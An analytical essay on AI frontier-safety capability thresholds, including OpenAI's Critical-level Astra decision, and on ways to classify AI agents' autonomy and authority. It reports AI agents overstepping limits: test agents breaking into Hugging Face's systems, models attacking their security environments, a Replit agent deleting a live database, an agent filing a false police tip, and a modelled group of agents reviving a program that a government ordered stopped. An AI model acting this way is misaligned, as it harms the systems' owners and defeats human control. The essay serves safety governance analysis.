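The threshold for automated AI research had become particularly hard to apply. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the first of two research thresholds if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds with a single one, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The new threshold is higher than the one Anthropic was struggling to show that its model hadn't crossed. In the meantime, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it didn't rely only on its judgement that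 the model fell short.

### Why is it so hard to rule out an ability?

Some of the difficulty is statistical. At 95% confidence, a model that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. That many trials are practical when a computer can run and mark the task, but much harder when each one needs a volunteer to spend weeks in a laboratory.

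The volunteers would also have to be doing the right task. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that risk is low. Passing doesn't establish that risk is high either, because a model may answer the questions correctly without being able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

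A company then has to decide how to act when test results are uncertain. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and a measured score can be wrong by up to 10 points either way. A score below 50 rules the danger out, and one above 70 confirms it. A company that applies safeguards whenever it can't rule the danger out will start them at 50, while one that waits for proof will start them at 70. The point where safeguards step up therefore depends on how the company handles uncertainty, and the model's ability may be rising smoothly through the whole range.

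Anthropic took the more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4, but its later decision about novel weapons was closer to the less cautious one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic found that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the higher threshold, the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

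*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this kind of reasoning. If a threshold describes only the finished ability, any missing piece of evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". The post proposes earlier warning levels, with triggers that the company sets in advance and that partial evidence can meet. Once a trigger was met, the company would have to justify not tightening its safeguards. This would leave less room for wishful thinking after the results are in. But there would be more levels to argue about, and a model that improved abruptly could pass several of them between one test and the next.

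Automated AI research has a similar grey area, since some of METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration are above the doubling that the company uses as its threshold and some are below it. The estimates and the threshold also start from different baselines, so even a precise estimate from METR wouldn't settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

### What happened to the replication threshold?

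In 2023, Anthropic's policy treated early signs of self-replication as one of the triggers for ASL-3. The company tested for them with a set of placeholder tasks. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced this trigger with a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic saw these general skills as a step towards automated AI research and other worrying abilities, including replication.

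Version 3.0 has no replication threshold. Its main categories are chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and a new category, high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with access to sensitive systems interferes with how its successors are trained or used. Anthropic didn't discuss replication when it explained the new version.

OpenAI's first framework covered replication in a category called Model Autonomy, which the company split up in April 2025. OpenAI kept thresholds for AI self-improvement but moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of topics for further research, explaining that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not mature enough. It also defined the topic to exclude harm that depends on abilities covered elsewhere, so a model that spread by breaking into computers would mostly fall under the cybersecurity thresholds.

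That is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same danger twice, but it leaves no threshold for spreading itself. The timing also looks odd, because Anthropic dropped the subject in the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the three Claude models in Palisade's replication tests. Still, the old trigger could not have shown where the tipping point was, which depends on defenders as well as the model.

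### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each risk area. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the framework as limiting development or release according to the rating. These limits applied only at the upper levels, so models rated low or medium could both be released. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels in 2025 because they had not affected its decisions.

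OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the two remaining levels. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
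| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
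| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

So OpenAI itself defines its two levels as different in kind. This makes most sense where the Critical definition requires no human involvement. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model can do nine. Only people who can do the tenth themselves, or hire an expert, can carry out the attack. Once the model learns that step, anyone with access to the model can try. The number of possible attackers could rise enormously even though the model has learned only one more step.

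Other parts of the definitions are matters of degree. Finding flaws in "many" critical systems might mean five or fifty, and a "well-defended" system may be only a little better protected than a "reasonably" well-defended one. On these terms, a model could move from High to Critical through many small improvements, without the danger ever changing abruptly.

### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence had arrived over the previous few days and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay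 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The extra monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

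OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results covered only a few systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether they amounted to "many".

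The threshold clearly forced a decision, but it is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and on 18 August the update was still only planned. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls, and restarted the large run on 28 August. The new security rules might count as the specification the framework required, but "halt" suggests something stricter than what happened.

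The threshold wasn't the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had paused some training after agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the first model OpenAI has called Critical, wasn't involved, so the agents were running on models below that level. The break-in fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a company that had waited for the threshold would have acted too late to prevent it.

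### Is a model just below the threshold more dangerous?

Safeguards get stricter at a threshold, so a model just below it can pose more risk than a more capable model just above it. The company that checked only invoices of $1,000 or more had the same problem with invoices just below its limit.

Astra's test results suggest that something similar could happen with AI models. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI rated High. About 41 attempts in 100 got through with Sol and 8.5 with Astra. Each successful attempt would have to do almost five times as much harm with Astra for the total to be the same. (It might, given what Astra can do, and a determined attacker can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 59% chance of getting through at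 least once.)

OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Neither model had its usual cyber safeguards in these tests, so the difference came from the models themselves. The tests closely resembled the Hugging Face incident, so Astra might behave less well in situations OpenAI hadn't anticipated.

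None of this establishes that Astra is safer overall. But High and Critical describe what a model could do without safeguards, not the risk that remains with them in place. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of the same model with the same underlying ability, but Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can get direct access to it.

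### Would tests catch a sudden change in time?

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was also below the higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has reviewed many of the companies' safety reports, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

The doubt is reasonable because a company can test only a model that it has at least partly trained. Tests of earlier models can warn of a sudden improvement only if something measurable changes first. The Astra case partly supports it. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so it had about six months' general warning and had strengthened its safeguards with each release. But it did not learn that Astra might be Critical until the model existed and staff were using it, and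 it introduced several of its security measures after that.

Neither company seems to have answered Mowshowitz directly, but both have given reasons to expect less abrupt change. One is Anthropic's 2024 remark about smooth improvement. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to think of artificial general intelligence as arriving in "a discontinuous moment" and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, a company can learn from its current model how to make the next one safe. Mowshowitz replied in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI had already gone through several discontinuous changes and would go through more.

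OpenAI's view is compatible with its claim that Critical models bring new kinds of danger, since a smooth rise in skill can still let a model complete the last step of an attack. But the view is less reassuring than it might seem, because even if abilities improve smoothly from month to month, a company that tests at long intervals will see jumps between its results.

The threshold for AI self-improvement can also be criticized for coming too late. A model counts as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (about 4 weeks instead of 20) and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have gone through about three generations, more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace, before a model met the second condition. The company would then have to halt development, but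 only at the end of the acceleration that the threshold was supposed to catch.

OpenAI does call the second condition a lagging indicator, and it intends the first, a superhuman research scientist, to give earlier notice. But research could become many times faster before a system that advanced exists. The High level is also meant to give OpenAI time to invest in security and safety research, but at that level the framework requires only stronger security. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace should be reached well before a fivefold acceleration.

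OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a rule that doesn't depend on a capability threshold. A company would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models, whether or not its tests had found a dangerous ability. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, partly because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability.

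## What would a better classification record?

A better classification would record what an agent has permission to do and who must deal with its mistakes. An autonomy level covers only part of this. Researchers and lawmakers have tried four other approaches: sorting systems by who is responsible, grading several properties separately, listing the limits on an agent's authority, and measuring the important quantities directly. Lists of limits show changes in an agent's powers most clearly, but they are long and hard to compare, which is a good reason to report a level as well.

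### Who is responsible?

Koopman, who called the SAE levels hopeless for educating the public, would sort automated driving by what the human has to do. Koopman (2021) proposed five modes for public discussion in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* and left engineers free to keep using the levels. Koopman (2022) reduced them to four modes in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*.

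| Mode | What the human does | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Drives, with some help | The driver, as in an ordinary car |
| Supervised automation | Watches the road, makes turns and intervenes when necessary | The driver, unless the automation is defective |
| Autonomous operation | Nothing | The automation |
| Vehicle testing | Guards against dangerous behaviour, after special training | The organisation running the test |

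None of these modes matches SAE Level 3. Koopman's principle is that a driver may choose to take control but the car may never force them to, so a car that can't continue has to stop safely by itself. The testing mode is meant to close the "level two loophole" by covering any vehicle that might do something dangerous that an ordinary driver couldn't correct. Koopman thinks this probably includes cars that turn at junctions by themselves, but accepts that the claim is controversial.

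A mode specifies the driver's duty but not whether the driver can perform it, so Koopman adds conditions. A car in supervised mode needs an effective way to check that the driver is paying attention. Its design also counts as defective if ordinary drivers have a worse safety record with automated steering than without it.

Otherwise the driver could become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) uses four similar modes in a proposed law on when a driver is partly to blame for a crash. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) adds that the manufacturer should be liable for the automation's negligence, judged by the standard of a reasonable human driver.

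The modes don't show how much harm a vehicle could do. Koopman's examples of autonomous operation include both local delivery vehicles and heavy lorries.

The split between "driving" and "riding" is simpler still. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* proposes using it, at least until researchers have developed and tested better ways to educate consumers. The split marks the point where a person no longer has to watch the road. But it fits Level 3 badly, because someone riding in a Level 3 car may have to start driving again within seconds.

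### How British law divides responsibility

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government must classify each self-driving feature it authorises as "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". A user-in-charge feature needs a person in the vehicle who could take control. For a no-user-in-charge feature, the law instead provides for a licensed operator who is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey.

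The Act also sets the moment at which responsibility returns to the human. If a car asks its user to take over and then drives through a red light while the user still has time to respond, the user has committed no offence. Once the time runs out, the user loses this protection, except where the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response. Liability can therefore jump at a particular second, even if the danger has been rising gradually.

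Unlike an SAE level, a UK authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances a feature can drive itself, and the government can suspend the authorisation after a single traffic infraction.

These categories have almost no practical record yet. The government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and that statement was still a draft in September, when ITS UK, a transport industry body, commented on it in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The same month, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported that Wayve's cars on Uber run as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver. A permit for driverless services had been available since May, but the service didn't use it. The driver's presence therefore reflects the choice of licence and isn't evidence of how well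 the cars could drive alone.

### Grading several properties

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the single level with a profile that grades four properties separately, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect an environment that matters to people. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

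| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but their efficacy grades differ because AlphaGo can only place stones on a board, while Claude can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a model's profile can change greatly when it gets new tools or moves to a new environment.

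Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade combines how much control an agent has with whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people). In effect, they add two ranks together, so agents that pose different risks can get the same grade. A program with complete control of a video game, which anyone can restart, gets a 3, and so does a robot that can make only a few limited movements but could injure someone. They describe the grades as heuristics and say the weights may need adjusting.

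An agent that deletes files on a company's servers also doesn't obviously fit any of the three environments, since it acts directly but doesn't move physical objects. Claude's environment counts as primarily mediated under this scheme.

### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues build a profile from an agent's code without running it. Reviewers look for particular settings and give each of five attributes one of three grades. The table leaves out the middle grade.

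| Attribute | What reviewers look for | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Permission to run code | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | A sealed-off container around the agent | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | A limit on how long agents can go on interacting | Fixed sequence | No limit |
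| Human involvement | The setting for when the agent asks for input | Always asks | Never asks |
| Observability | Logs and displays | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs |

Code inspection takes few resources, and it can't cause harm because the agent never runs. But the settings can be misleading, since one agent may consult the user as required while the sub-agents it starts work without consulting anybody. Cihon and colleagues also couldn't settle whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how users and agents interact, which their own levels depend on.

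Lassiter and Bent use a different set of five properties (interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time) and collect existing measures for each. One measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using a tool well, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that uses tools well eight times, misuses one once and ignores a better one once scores 0.65. The index is better evidence of skill than of risk, because the score is the same whether the misuse was a badly worded search or a deleted database.

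### Limits on authority

A company could write the equivalent of a self-driving car's operational design domain for an AI agent. For the payment service's coding agent, it might read:

- It may edit files and run tests in the payment project.
- It may read the cloud account's logs but not change anything there.
- It may spend up to $50 a day on computing.
- It may start up to three other agents, none with more authority than it has.
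- It needs a person's consent for anything that nobody can undo.
- It must stop during a system outage.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that would keep such limits up to date. The company sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the software can reduce that authority below the ceiling when the evidence for trusting the agent no longer applies. For example, a company may have tested a trading agent only in calm markets. If the market crashes, the software could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or let it only make recommendations, even though the agent and its credentials have not changed.

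A trade that the software approved before the crash may still be waiting in a queue. Each approval therefore carries a version number, and the software rejects the trade if the agent's authority has changed since.

Limits on authority can't always be ranked. Suppose one agent can make trades of up to $10,000 with a person's approval, and another can make trades of up to $1,000 without it. Neither has strictly more authority. Shajari leaves such pairs unranked, whereas giving each agent a single level would rank one above the other or make them equal.

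A better classification would also record the default, meaning whether an agent can take actions that its rules don't mention. Shajari's software blocks any consequential action that nobody has explicitly permitted. In the Anthropic test that led to the false police tip, the instructions instead listed forbidden actions, and form submissions were not among them. An enforced list of permitted actions would have prevented the tip, provided the list did not include web forms.

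Enforcement is the main weakness. The Replit agent that deleted a live database had been told to show its changes first, but the software didn't enforce this. Shajari accepts that writing down a requirement doesn't protect anyone if software can't observe or enforce it. The proposal's tests covered only simulated trading, so they are not evidence that it would prevent harm elsewhere.

Limits can also fail when agents work together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses by hand a model of five agents that help run a computing system. In the model, a government has ordered a dangerous program on the system to stop, and no single agent can restart it. But the scheduling agent can classify the program as critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover. The agent that keeps services running can then start the copy. Of the 31 possible groups of one or more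 agents, 10 can defeat the order.

In this model, a group of agents can do whatever one agent with all their permissions could do. One precaution would therefore be to classify agents that share a system as if they were one agent. However, the model contains no real AI, and it doesn't show how often agents would combine their permissions.

### Measurements with danger points

A company could also report measured quantities and mark the values at which danger changes. These could include the catch rate, the reproduction number R, and the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that task length, based on how long similar work takes people, could be a rough measure of goal complexity.

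Of the marked values, only R = 1 is a real tipping point. The catch rate has no such point, so a minimum of 90% would be the company's choice, as would a limit on task length. If a company marked all three the same way, readers could easily take them for equally sharp changes.

Measurements are useful for showing change between danger points. Measuring the bored developer's catch rate would show its drop from 95% to 20%, which the agent's autonomy level doesn't reflect.

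Good measurements are scarce. Suppose a company plants 20 errors and its reviewer catches 18. The reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of R outside the laboratory. The miss rate and R both depend on people as well as the agent, so measurements of them can go out of date when a reviewer leaves or a security team gets slower.

### One agent under every scheme

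Suppose the developer lets the coding agent run every command without approval, gives it the credentials for the company's cloud account, and allows it to start other agents. If the developer then removes only the credentials, the agent can no longer delete the live customer database directly, though it could still write faulty code that someone installs.

| Scheme | With credentials | Without credentials | Does the classification change? |
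|---|---|---|---|
| Levels by user role | Level 5 | Level 5, or Level 4 if the agent asks for the credentials | Perhaps |
| Four responsibility modes | Testing, but without the trained supervisor | The same | No |
| UK legal split | User in charge while the developer is at the computer, no user in charge otherwise | The same | No |
| Four-property profile | Autonomy 5, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 | Efficacy 2, the rest the same | Yes, by one grade |
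| Code inspection | Most autonomous grade for everything except observability | The same | No |
| Limits on authority | May change live systems | May not change live systems | Yes |
| Measurements | Human catch rate 0%, R unknown | Human catch rate 0%, R unknown but probably lower | Only if someone estimates R |

These ratings are approximate, especially for the two schemes designed for cars.

Losing access to credentials can change an agent's user-role level. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a Level 4 agent that lacks a password asks its user for it, while a Level 5 agent tries to solve the problem or finds another way to do the job. Without the credentials, the coding agent might therefore drop to Level 4 because it now has to ask. If the developer has told it never to ask, it stays at Level 5, but that design would be more dangerous because the agent may go looking for credentials that someone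 left in a file.

The responsibility mode doesn't change, but it exposes a different problem. A system operating autonomously must recognise when it needs help and stay safe until help arrives. A coding agent doesn't meet that standard if only a person would notice its mistakes. It belongs in testing, but testing requires a trained supervisor, which this agent doesn't have.

Code inspection doesn't detect this change because the agent can run any code with or without the credentials. That already puts it at the top of the scale, which has no higher grade for access to live systems. So a five-attribute profile can hide a change in an agent's powers just as a single level can. The four-property profile does better, but a reader who sees only that efficacy has fallen from 3 to 2 can't tell what the agent has lost.

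R would probably fall because an agent with cloud credentials could set up copies of itself on machines the company pays for. Without those credentials, it would have to rent machines or break into them.

The list of limits shows the change exactly, as long as it also covers the other agents. Taking the credentials away from the coding agent achieves very little if it can start a deployment agent that still has them.

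### Why keep levels?

A level is short. Someone comparing ten coding agents can take in ten numbers much faster than ten lists of permissions.

Lawmakers also need a manageable number of categories. Even without the zero grades, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has 625 possible combinations. No law could set a rule for each, so somebody would have to group them, and the groups would probably amount to levels. *Levels of Autonomy* proposes a scale of autonomy to help decide who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm. It uses the British law as a case study, although that law has only two categories and a list of conditions.

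People also tend to reduce profiles to single scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel merge two rankings into one efficacy grade. Liu and colleagues reduce all their questions to three risk tiers, and Cihon and colleagues suggest that later work could develop more holistic levels from their five attributes. If people will want one number anyway, a clearly defined level is better than an average that each buyer calculates differently, with the errors that come from doing arithmetic on ranks.

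Feng and colleagues also propose certifying an agent's level. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit like METR, would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask the developer for changes. Other developers could read the certificate before combining the agent with their own. A system of only Level 1 agents would have every agent waiting for instructions, while one of only Level 5 agents could be hard to steer.

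A change of tools cancels the certificate, so a developer who gave the coding agent cloud credentials would probably have to renew it, even if the agent stayed at Level 5. The outside body would then learn of a change that the level doesn't show. A buyer who looked only at the level would not, so these reasons support keeping levels as a summary more than they support using levels alone.

### A level with a list of danger points

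One compromise is to report the level with a list of the danger points an agent has crossed, keeping the label short enough for a buyer to read. The coding agent's label might read: "Level 5. Can change live systems. Can start other agents without limit. Nobody checks irreversible actions beforehand." When the developer removes the credentials from every agent involved, only "Can change live systems" comes off the label.

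A sensible rule for the list would be to include anything that opens a new route to serious harm or disables a safeguard. That would cover access to live systems but not a slightly faster model. Some entries would have to be combinations, such as the ability to read customer records, receive messages from strangers and send data outside the company.

The same list could include measured danger points, such as an estimated R above 1. If nobody has made the measurement, the label should show that, because buyers could easily take a missing entry as good news.

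Liu and colleagues' risk tiers already work partly like this, but a high tier doesn't show which answer put the agent there. Recording that answer would take little effort, and it would distinguish an agent that handles sensitive data from one whose actions nobody can undo.

A list of danger points has its own weaknesses. Companies and regulators would add entries more readily than they removed them, and few people would read a label with 30 warnings. A company could keep an agent just short of an entry, for example by limiting it to 1,000 sub-agents so that it doesn't count as unlimited. The list also doesn't show how likely the agent is to cause harm.

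### Would people apply an alternative more consistently?

There is little evidence that reviewers would classify agents consistently. The most useful figures come from the code inspections by Cihon and colleagues. The reviewers' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest on orchestration (0.67) and lower on environment (0.60) and observability (0.47).

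They agreed least about actions, which is discouraging because a level based on the user's role leaves out what an agent can do. Reviewers might find it easier to check which credentials an agent holds than to judge from code what it could do, but this would need testing.

The evidence from cars is no more encouraging. Plainer wording than SAE's had mixed results in the survey by Seppelt and colleagues. Koopman argued in Streetsblog that any scheme for the public has to be clear from a single picture. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't show that drivers understand the four modes better. Software like Shajari's can apply written limits consistently, but two companies might write very different limits for the same agent.

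Researchers could test the schemes directly and inexpensively. They could have several reviewers use each scheme to classify the same 20 agents from descriptions, then change one important permission in half of the descriptions and have the reviewers classify the agents again. They could count how often the reviewers agreed and how often the classification changed when the permission did. Levels might produce high agreement but rarely change with the permission, since reviewers could all place both versions of the coding agent at Level 5.
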